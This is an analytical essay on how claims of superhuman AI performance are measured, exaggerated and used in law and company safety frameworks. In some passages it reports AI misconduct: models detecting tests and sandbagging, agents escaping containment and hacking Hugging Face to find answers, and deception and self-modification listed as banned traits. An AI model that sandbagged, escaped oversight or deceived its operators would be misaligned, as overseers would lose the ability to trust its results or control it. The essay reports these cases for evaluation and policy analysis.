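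The calculation depends on whether the safeguards work. If they prevent only a tenth of the loss, the chance of danger has to reach 10 percent before they are worth using. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and few of them used Opus 4, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that a safeguard works just because a framework requires it.

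Laboratory trials could make these decisions more accurate, but they are slow. A team of four spent more than a year on the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what scores on the quicker benchmarks mean, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Benchmarks were enough to rule out danger when models scored below experts, but models now beat experts on most of them.

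The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. Anthropic kept that option when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use in June 2026. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A company that lets people download a model can't tighten the safeguards on copies they already have, so the evidence it collects before release matters more.

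Some of that evidence is still limited. Before deciding on the release of its Beam model in November 2026, the AI company Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival model, with planning work on a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company used the trial as one of several inputs. The trial involved few people and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Such a trial could miss a substantial difference between the models, and even a reliable finding of no difference would not show how much help either one gives.

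## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases run from 2015 to 2026, and their human baselines range from one person labelling photographs to one of the world's best Go players. The table dates each case from its best-known claim and shows how long it took for someone to retest that claim with better human baselines, data or conditions. The radiology and language cases each include several claims, so most entries in those rows refer to the pneumonia detector CheXNet and the reading test SQuAD, respectively.

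| Case | People compared | Task tested | Authors' qualification | Policy use | Time until first serious reassessment | Direction of the correction | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (2015) | One practised annotator | Labelling photographs, with five guesses each | Machines do not recognise objects better in general | Sign of progress in two White House reports | 4 years with new photographs, 5 with more people | Down | Best model about level with trained people on the original photographs in 2020 |
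| Speech (2016) | Professional transcribers doing routine work | Transcribing recorded phone calls | Human figure is for industry-standard transcription | Listed as a breakthrough in a US defence report | 5 months | Down | Machines ahead of commercial transcribers on these calls, less reliable for some speakers |
| Radiology (2017) | Four radiologists | Finding pneumonia on X-rays | No side views or patient histories | For mammograms, a British review and then a trial | About 1 year | Down | Radiologists with AI find more breast cancers; the US has more radiologists than in 2016 |
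| Go (2016) | Lee Sedol | Winning a five-game match | Claim covered only Go | South Korea's AI fund, perhaps China's AI plan | 6 years, on a later program | Average strength confirmed, reliability down | Programs usually beat professionals but have weaknesses that people can exploit |
| Language (2018) | Crowd workers | Highlighting answers in Wikipedia paragraphs | People still understand nuance better | Charts, including one in an international safety report | 2 years | Down | Systems passed trained readers on the original test in 2020 |
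| Software (2025) | Contractors new to the code | Self-contained programming tasks | People who know the code would probably be faster | Forecasts and calls for a pause | About 1 year | Horizons up, growth rate almost unchanged | Horizon of about a working week, with weaker results on open-ended work |
| Biology and hacking (2025–26) | Virologists in their own fields; no measured group for hacking | Laboratory troubleshooting; attacks on simulated networks | Hacking test had no active defenders | Company safeguards, delayed releases, official advice | About 1 year for biology | Down for novices in a laboratory, up for hacking | No large trial with 2026 biology models; hardest hacking test saturated |

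### Where the meaning changed

The description of the human baseline usually changed first, in the paper itself or the company's announcement. One annotator's performance became "human-level" in the subtitle of the Microsoft image paper. Transcribers on a routine job became "a person" in the company's speech announcement, and four Stanford doctors became "practicing radiologists" in the CheXNet paper. Journalists and officials picked up these general terms. The Go result was harder to inflate in this way because the human baseline was a named player.

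The task under discussion changed when someone explained why the result mattered. The White House started with labeling photographs, then discussed workplace tasks. An Alibaba scientist started with highlighting words, then discussed answering patients' questions. Hinton moved from reading images to the careers of radiologists in a single talk. When Our World in Data retitled the *Dynabench* chart, the subject changed from how quickly tests stop being useful to how quickly AI was improving.

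### Exaggeration between paper, press release and news

The best measurements of such changes come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal papers behind them and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying an animal study to people. Between 33 and 40 percent of the releases were exaggerated, depending on the type.

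When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. The figures were 86 and 10 percent for animal studies, and 58 and 17 percent for advice. The paper reports the causal result as odds 20 times as high, which can sound like 20 times as many exaggerated stories. The percentage of stories that exaggerated was 4.5 times as high.

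Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under the same title, with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims and animal studies were similar, but the link for advice disappeared. The coding rules may explain this. If a press officer added a sensible warning to a release, such as not to eat too much chocolate, coders had to record it as an exaggeration if the paper didn't include it.

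The link between press releases and headlines might arise only because press officers and journalists misread the same paper in the same way. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases. For each release, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause, both, or neither. The press offices could refuse. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories when the researchers had offered wording to match the evidence and in 52 percent when they had not. The effect was small partly because many releases without that offer were already careful.

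The trial's most useful figures for AI come from comparing the releases as the press offices finally issued them, a comparison that is no longer randomised. When a release explained what the study could show about cause, 20 percent of the stories did too, but none did when the release left the explanation out. Coverage of Microsoft's speech result lost caveats in the same way. The company's announcement included them, but CNA's summary three months later had none.

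Researchers can also omit qualifications from their own papers. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared AI with doctors on medical images. The typical study had four experts in its comparison group. Twenty-three abstracts described the AI as superior, and none of them mentioned that it still needed testing on new patients as they came in. Seven papers claimed the system was ready for clinical use, though researchers had tested only two of those seven systems that way in a real clinic.

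Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, found similar habits in 423 studies from 2023. In 56 percent, the abstract's conclusions focused on the statistically significant results, and 24 percent recommended changes to clinical practice without testing the system on outside data. Their definition of spin is debatable, because they counted words such as "might" as a subtle way to suggest a stronger finding, while in the press office trial the same word counted as properly cautious.

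### Testing the explanations

Weak human baselines account for much of the error in three cases. Better-prepared people beat the earlier human scores on ImageNet, family phone calls and SQuAD. A strong baseline helped the Go claim hold. The virology baseline was also strong, since experts answered questions in their own fields, but their scores revealed little about what a novice could do in a laboratory. A faulty baseline can also make AI look worse. For example, METR's time horizons would be longer if METR counted its contractors' failed attempts.

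Cost helps explain why weak baselines persist. *The Benchmark Ceiling* includes an economic model in which the maker of a test pays the whole cost of making it valid but receives only a share, α, of the benefit. Suppose a careful human baseline would cost $30,000 and be worth a total of $100,000 to everyone who relies on the test. If α is 0.2, the maker would receive only $20,000 of that benefit, so it won't pay for the baseline.

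Lost qualifications misled readers about the speech and reading results, but there is little sign that they changed any decisions. The White House reports omitted the second annotator, but their recommendations would probably have been the same with the full figures. Hinton's forecast did not lose a qualification in retelling. The longer version of his remark allowed ten years instead of five, and the forecast was wrong even with the extra time.

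The errors with the most at stake came from assuming that a system that did well on a test could do the whole job. Hospitals that followed Hinton's advice would have stopped training doctors they turned out to need. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the convention of calling a task "solved" once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They propose also measuring how much people achieve with the system, since the two results can differ. In one study they cite, making an AI more accurate on its own made the human–AI team perform worse, because people found the AI harder to predict.

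Kulveit and colleagues expect tests of AI alone to greatly underestimate the danger of misuse. The 2025 biology studies suggest the opposite, since the best model alone outscored novices using AI on most tests. Testing a model alone can underestimate the danger if people add something the model lacks, or overestimate it if they fail to use what the model offers.

Publicity is the hardest explanation to test. Companies clearly care about scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. But the soundest of the seven claims came from a heavily promoted match, and Hinton had no product to launch when he misjudged radiology. Incentives better explain which score a company announces. Alibaba and Microsoft announced the SQuAD score on which their systems narrowly beat humans, but not the one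 on which they trailed.

It is also unclear whether exaggeration makes news coverage more likely. In the British data from 2011, 57 percent of releases with an exaggerated causal claim got coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues again found no significant advantage, but they cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. Press officers may also respond to criticism, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in such claims after the 2014 paper.

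### Three kinds of correction

In some cases, the comparison with humans was flawed, and a fairer one on the same task gave a different result. This happened with the image, speech and reading claims, and with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Anyone relying on these figures has reason to replace them.

Other comparisons were accurate but narrow. AlphaGo did beat Lee, and o3 did outscore virologists on questions in their own specialties. But these results don't show whether a Go program can withstand deliberate attack or whether a novice using AI can succeed at lab work. More precise scores on the same tests wouldn't show this either, because these are different tasks from the ones tested.

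A claim can also be premature, meaning that it was false or unsupported at the time but later came true. The image, speech and reading claims also fit this description. The five-person ImageNet study, published in 2020, found that the 2015 claim had been about five years early. An official who read the study that year and concluded that people were still far ahead would already have been out of date.

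*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that researchers on language systems often made unjustified claims about what the best systems could not do. The paper also acknowledges that hype is real and calls a 2018 claim of human parity in translation a severe overstatement. A reader who discounts every superhuman claim by the same amount will therefore misjudge some of them. Corrections before 2025 mostly lowered the claims, while forecasts of coding and hacking ability in 2025 and 2026 mostly had to be raised.

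### How strong the pattern is

This comparison covers only seven cases, chosen partly because someone had reassessed them, so it may overrepresent wrong claims. Suppose 20 of 100 claims of superhuman performance are wrong, and others recheck half of the wrong claims and a tenth of the sound ones. They will recheck 10 wrong claims and 8 sound ones, so more than half of the rechecked claims will be wrong, compared with a fifth of all claims. The cases can show how claims fail but not how often, because nobody knows the real rates.

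Many superhuman results had margins too large for these corrections to matter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) reports that the best system on RACE, a set of questions from Chinese school English exams, beat the human baseline by almost 20 points. Practice and feedback raised people's scores on SQuAD by about 4 points, and a similar gain on RACE would still have left people well behind.

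Nagendran and colleagues partly address the selection problem, because they searched for every study that met their criteria, whether or not anyone had disputed it. They judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias. This suggests weak methods were common, at least in medical imaging up to 2019, though a study with weak methods can still reach the right answer.

Two completed randomised trials had opposite results. In one, an AI system diagnosed cataracts in children with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for senior consultants. The same system had scored 98 percent in an earlier test. In the other trial, doctors who had AI help during a colonoscopy found a type of growth called an adenoma in 29 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent for doctors without it.

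### What evidence of influence would look like

A citation shows that somebody included a result in a document. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing research impact, describes several ways policymakers can use research. Instrumental use applies it directly to a decision. Conceptual use changes how officials think about a subject, perhaps over years. Symbolic use supports a position they already held for other reasons, and it is hard to detect because they may not admit or even realise they are doing it.

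The text of a document often doesn't show which of these happened. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes a study of 885 policy documents in which about a third of the mentions of research summarised findings and about a third supported policy claims. Either kind of mention could have been added after the decision. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) quotes a warning that the evidence officials cite differs from the evidence they report using. It also notes that policy documents cite review papers more often than ordinary articles, which would favour compilations such as the AI Index over the papers that contain the full qualifications.

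Better evidence would include drafts from before and after a result, minutes in which officials discuss it, or a rule written in advance that ties an action to a score. The best evidence would be a comparison with a similar decision where the score was different.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied one framework to two models and gave the stricter safeguards only to Opus 4, which had helped people more in the novice trials. Other evidence contributed to the decision, but this was still instrumental use of the trial results. Another example of instrumental use is OpenAI's suspension of some work on Astra when the model neared the company's highest hacking threshold. In Britain, the review of mammogram AI identified missing evidence that a government-funded trial is now collecting. That review had a clearer influence than the original superhuman claim.

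South Korea's president named the AlphaGo match as a reason for spending more on AI. But Gizmodo reported that one major item, a research centre with money from Samsung and LG, was already in preparation and that the match sped it up. The match did influence the spending, but it may have mostly affected the timing.

The evidence for China is thinner than it looks, because Ding, Quartz and an article from the American think tank CNAS (2017) all rely on the same New York Times report. Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate motive. He also found signs that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point, so the White House reports of 2016 may have influenced the plan too.

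The only known uses of the image and speech results are conceptual or symbolic. The software forecasts have led to proposals for a pause, which depend heavily on the measurements, but no government has adopted one. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) quotes a definition under which research impact has "to be demonstrated rather than assumed". By that standard, influence is well established only for company safeguards, British breast screening and, with the reservation about timing, South Korea's fund.

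### General models, agents and tests that expire

For current systems, the gap between passing a test and doing a job may be smaller than the older cases suggest. An ImageNet classifier could only label pictures, whereas a model that passes a bar exam can also draft letters, search contracts and answer clients' follow-up questions, so its score is more likely to come with other useful abilities. But this breadth makes it harder to choose a human baseline, because no one person is an expert in every field the model covers.

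The scores of agents, which carry out many steps on their own, depend on the time, money and software that testers give them. When an agent fails, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability or the resources. Human scores depend on time and money too, but the transcribers improved by a few points when they took more care, whereas a change of setup raised an OpenAI model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 70 to 100 percent.

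Tests also expire sooner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* gives each question a power to separate the leading models:

*d* = φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, from 0 to 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is highest when *θ* equals *c*, so a question that is far too easy or far too hard does not distinguish between models. The questions in a fixed test keep the same *θ* while *c* rises. ImageNet was still worth reassessing five years after the 2015 claim, but the hacking range Zero Energy was already saturated when its first results came out. A reassessment that takes a year may now describe a model that few people still use.

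Some recent models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Eriksson and colleagues point to research in which developers made models deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. A model that sandbagged would make the human baseline look stronger than it is, and repeating the test with more questions or better-trained people would not reveal the error. Testers would need other evidence, such as the model's performance on similar work outside the test.

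## What current laws and safety frameworks ask of a comparison with humans

Laws on advanced AI mostly do not set a human baseline. They define which models they cover by computing power, and they describe the dangers in terms of deaths, damage and weapons. Companies' safety frameworks compare AI with people more often, but usually don't specify how testers should measure human performance.

### Computing power, people and outcomes

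The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027, with amendments that bring it close to California's law.

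The table also covers three company frameworks, which the companies revise often: Anthropic's as of the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI's from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Rule or framework | Computing power | Comparison with people | Outcome | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Above 10²⁵ operations | None fixed; companies define their own risk levels | Large-scale harm, for example from weapons or cyberattacks | Framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, public summaries where needed |
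| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | "Expert-level assistance" with weapons | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Public framework, and a report on each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Close to California's | Close to California's | Similar documents, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic | No fixed amount | Help for people with basic technical training; work of an entry-level researcher | Weapons that such people could make and use | Public framework and model reports |
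| OpenAI | No fixed amount | Help for novices compared with 2021 tools; work of a mid-career engineer | Pace of AI progress | Public framework and model reports |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed amount | Work of any Google team that improves AI | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | Public framework and model reports |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the European rules but not under either state's. The EU judges a model's ability by whether it matches the most advanced AI models, not by comparing it with people, so the standard rises as the field improves. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmarks help to decide this under Article 51 of the Act. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing than the threshold.

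The phrase "expert-level assistance" in California's law implies a comparison with people, but the law doesn't define an expert. If the phrase refers to the quality of a model's answers, OpenAI's o3 probably met the standard in 2025 by outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions. If it refers to what a user can then do, the laboratory trial with novices that year was too small to show whether models meet it. The ambiguity has limited effect for now, because the law mainly requires developers to publish their own thresholds and methods and then follow them. Neither state requires a developer to report a human score.

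Thresholds based on outcomes avoid the question of which people to test, but nobody can check before release whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths. So companies have to identify which abilities might cause that harm, and then they again need a comparison with people.

OpenAI's threshold for biology uses an unusually specific baseline, based on how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the standard from loosening as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines. It also makes the comparison hard to run, because a control group recruited today would use today's internet and might do better than people could have done in 2021. The measured uplift would then be too small.

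The thresholds for AI research refer to jobs. A model would reach Anthropic's if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and Google DeepMind's if it could replace any team working on AI at about the same total cost. A benchmark score alone cannot show that a model has reached either threshold. OpenAI's highest threshold is a "superhuman" AI research scientist or, alternatively, a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The alternative is easier to measure because nobody has to choose which scientists to compare the AI with, but the company would confirm that the threshold had been reached only after months of very fast progress.

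### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a criminal law that includes a comparison with people. Sanders's announcement cited an incident rather than a benchmark. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

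The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders bill changed within three weeks. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In the bill as introduced, a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) shortened this to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which leaves out how many domains count.

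Whether a model is legal could depend on which people it is compared with. In a hypothetical case, a regulator divides cognitive work into 20 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 17 of them, a typical professional in 12 and the best specialist in 6. A majority is 11 domains, so the model is superintelligent by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The regulator could also change the result by splitting mathematics into five domains or merging it with physics. Under the earlier wording, even six domains might have counted as "a broad range".

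The bill's second definition, the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, needs no human baseline. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

A separate ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which criticizes the bill. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

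These traits are easier to test for than "superhuman", but most of them lack a scale. A model that bluffs in a card game and one that hides a security breach from its operators both deceive humans. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason argues that this hardly matters, because the sponsors said that today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

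That reading fits the text, and stopping current development is part of the bill's purpose. It fits less well with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, or with his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The pause would end when the department was ready, but a model with a listed trait would presumably remain illegal. When asked how a narrower ban on self-improving AI would work, Casar referred to this bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

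A vague definition of superintelligence matters more in a bill with criminal penalties than in one that sets up a testing programme. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would create a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, its definition of superintelligence includes matching or exceeding people "across most domains", operating autonomously for long periods, and having the potential to modify itself to escape control. The programme would have to assess superintelligence, so officials could refine the definition as they tested. The Sanders–Casar bill carries up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason notes, covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer would need to know before training a model which test it must not pass.

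Naming a benchmark and a group of people in the law would provide that certainty, but only for a while. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, which also contains the economic model described earlier, treats a score as a model's true quality plus bias and noise:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *q* is the quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity, which falls as models saturate the test. If *B* halves, the noise in the score doubles. A legal limit of, say, 80 percent would stay in force while the score that triggers it became less informative.

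A better law would state the harm and have an agency choose the tests and the people AI is compared with, publish its reasons, and update those choices. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by having California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions each year. The agency could still choose badly or give in to pressure from companies, but correcting a regulation usually takes less time than amending a statute.

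### Three questions about a claim

Officials also need a way to check the claims companies bring to them. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking what exactly the claim is, what the testers measured, and whether the measurement supports the claim. Their brief uses GPQA as its example, but the same questions apply to the phrase in California's law.

Suppose a company reports that its model does not give "expert-level assistance" with biological weapons, because it scored below virologists on a troubleshooting test. Expert-level assistance is a construct, meaning something abstract that nobody can measure directly. The company measured a criterion, the share of questions the model answered correctly. The brief recommends that an official consider five kinds of validity to connect the criterion to the construct.

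Content validity depends on how much of the relevant work a test covers, and a test about failed experiments leaves out planning and obtaining materials. Criterion validity depends on whether the score agrees with an established measure, such as a trial of what people achieve in a laboratory. Construct validity depends on whether the score reflects expertise or something else, such as skill at multiple-choice questions. External validity depends on whether the result would hold for other users and settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the result, including on vaccine researchers if a company blocks their questions.

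In this example the company's claim would probably fail on content and criterion validity. The official would then know that this test couldn't establish that the model was safe, but not whether the model was dangerous. The brief is mainly about companies that overstate their models' abilities, but a claim that a model lacks an ability needs the same scrutiny. Companies have more reason to make such claims when crossing a threshold brings extra costs.

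Salaudeen and colleagues propose that, before release, a developer whose system will be used in a critical field such as healthcare should have to state which claims its tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence for them. The proposal leaves open how much evidence is enough. That depends on the consequences of the claim being wrong, which a validity scorecard can't determine.

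### What STREAM asks companies to report

The three questions are useful only if a company publishes enough detail to answer them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, lists the details that outsiders need. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test could get full marks if the company reported it fully.

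Under STREAM, a company's report that uses a human baseline should describe the participants and how the testers recruited them. It should give statistics on their performance and explain any differences between their test and the model's. It should also explain how the testers got participants to perform at their best, which would cover matters such as time limits, pay and internet access.

A company without a human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another comparison. This option matters as models surpass what experts can do. For example, a company can use a cyber range that no person has completed to test whether a new model gets further than the last one.

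Under other items, companies should state in advance what results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

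Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. Each report did much worse on its own. Gemini's report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another.

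An official needs both human scores and confidence intervals to judge whether a model is really ahead of people. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled intervals. Each company could have added what was missing by following a rival's example.

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how a different combination of results would have changed its overall estimate of risk. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a company followed its rule or adjusted the rule to fit the result.

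These findings cover three reports, all published before the standard existed, from companies that were already among the most open. Reed and colleagues had to use judgement in scoring the reports, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time, so the totals are a poor guide to reports from 2026. The items that no company reported are more likely to still be missing, because disclosing some of them could expose trade secrets or help attackers.

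### Cost, delay and too few experts

Companies can reasonably object that they don't have time for a long list of requirements, since staff often run tests and write them up under intense pressure before a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that a fixed list saves time by removing doubt about what to include. That is convincing for most items, because a company can copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced a test, but less so for new human baselines, which take money and months of work.

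Finding suitable experts is harder still. Suppose 60 people in the world know a particular kind of laboratory work well enough to set a baseline. Fifteen write the questions and ten check them, so 25 can't take the test. If one in five of the rest agrees to take it, the baseline comes from seven people. If their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for their average extends about 11 points either way. When the questions are too easy for the next model, the testers need new questions and more experts to write them.

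*The Benchmark Ceiling* predicts that this will get more expensive. Useful questions have to get harder as models improve, and the paper assumes that the cost of writing one rises faster than its difficulty. If cost rose with the square of difficulty, for instance, doubling the difficulty would quadruple the cost of each question. The paper supports its argument about scarcity with data on more than a thousand professionals from the platform micro1, but how cost rises with difficulty is an assumption.

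Publishing a test's questions can also damage the test by letting them leak into training data, whereas publishing the procedure helps outsiders judge the result. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends protected pools of questions that testers keep updating, with public procedures, independent oversight and some public funding. Testers can still publish a sample question, as STREAM requests, because one question reveals very little. Reed and colleagues suggest removing sensitive parts, such as the name of a virus.

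A more demanding human baseline can make a safety test less cautious. Some testers treat a score below expert level as a reason to rule out danger. If a company replaces typical experts with the best experts available, its models will stay below the baseline for longer and the safeguards will arrive later. If the danger comes from novices with AI help, the money for a more demanding baseline might be better spent on an uplift study, which measures how much the AI improves novices' performance.

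These objections are a good reason not to require a new expert baseline for every model, but a company should still describe the baseline it already has.

### When a better baseline should change the decision

Whether a better baseline is worth its cost depends on the decision it could change. The numbers in this example are invented. Before a test, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. The model then beats the human baseline. If that result is three times as likely when the capability is real as when it isn't, the company multiplies the odds by three:

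0.20/0.80 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75/1.75 = 43 percent

If the baseline came from hurried people with little training, many harmless models would beat them too, so the result would be only 1.5 times as likely when the capability is real as when it is not. The odds would then be 0.375, a probability of 27 percent.

A company that adds safeguards above 10 percent should add them in both cases. One that adds them above 35 percent should add them at 43 percent but not at 27 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

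| Chance before the test | After a win over a strong baseline | After a win over a weak baseline | Does baseline quality change the 10% rule? | The 35% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 43% | 27% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 67% | 50% | No | No |

The quality of the baseline matters when the threshold lies between the two results. An official could therefore start by asking a company for its threshold and its estimate before the test, and spend less time on the baseline if no plausible correction would move the result across the threshold.

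If the threshold does lie between them, the company can repeat the test with better-prepared people. Suppose a dangerous model has a 96 percent chance of beating the weak baseline and a 90 percent chance of beating the strong one, while a harmless model's chances are 64 and 30 percent. These figures give the ratios of 1.5 and 3 used above. Suppose too that any model that beats the strong baseline also beats the weak one. A model that has beaten the weak baseline then has a 60 percent chance of beating the strong one. A win raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 27 to 43 percent, and a loss lowers it to about 4 percent.

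Suppose the model will be in use for a year. Without safeguards, a dangerous model would cause $100 million of harm, spread evenly over the year. Safeguards would prevent all of it and cost $35 million, so they are worth adding only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 35 percent. At about 27 percent, the company goes without them and expects $27.3 million of harm. An immediate second test would lower the expected cost of harm and safeguards combined to $22.6 million, which makes the test worth $4.7 million.

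The saving shrinks as the test takes longer, because the model is in use without safeguards during the test. If the test takes three months, the saving is $3.5 million. If the test costs $2 million, it stops being worthwhile when it takes just under seven months.

If the safeguards cost less, say $10 million a year, the company should add them at once rather than wait for the better test. The threshold for adding them would be 10 percent, and the probability is already well above that. Three months without safeguards would bring an expected $6.8 million of harm, while three months of safeguards would cost $2.5 million. The company should still run the better test afterwards, because a loss to the strong baseline would lower the probability to 4 percent and justify removing the safeguards.

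The calculation depends on a ratio that nobody knows for a real test. A company could estimate it from older models by checking how many beat the baseline but gave people little real help in later trials. The calculation also assumes that the harm builds up gradually and that the company can add safeguards later. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, or if people can download the model and keep it, the company should consider delaying the release while it collects better evidence. People who would have used the model would go without its benefits during the delay.
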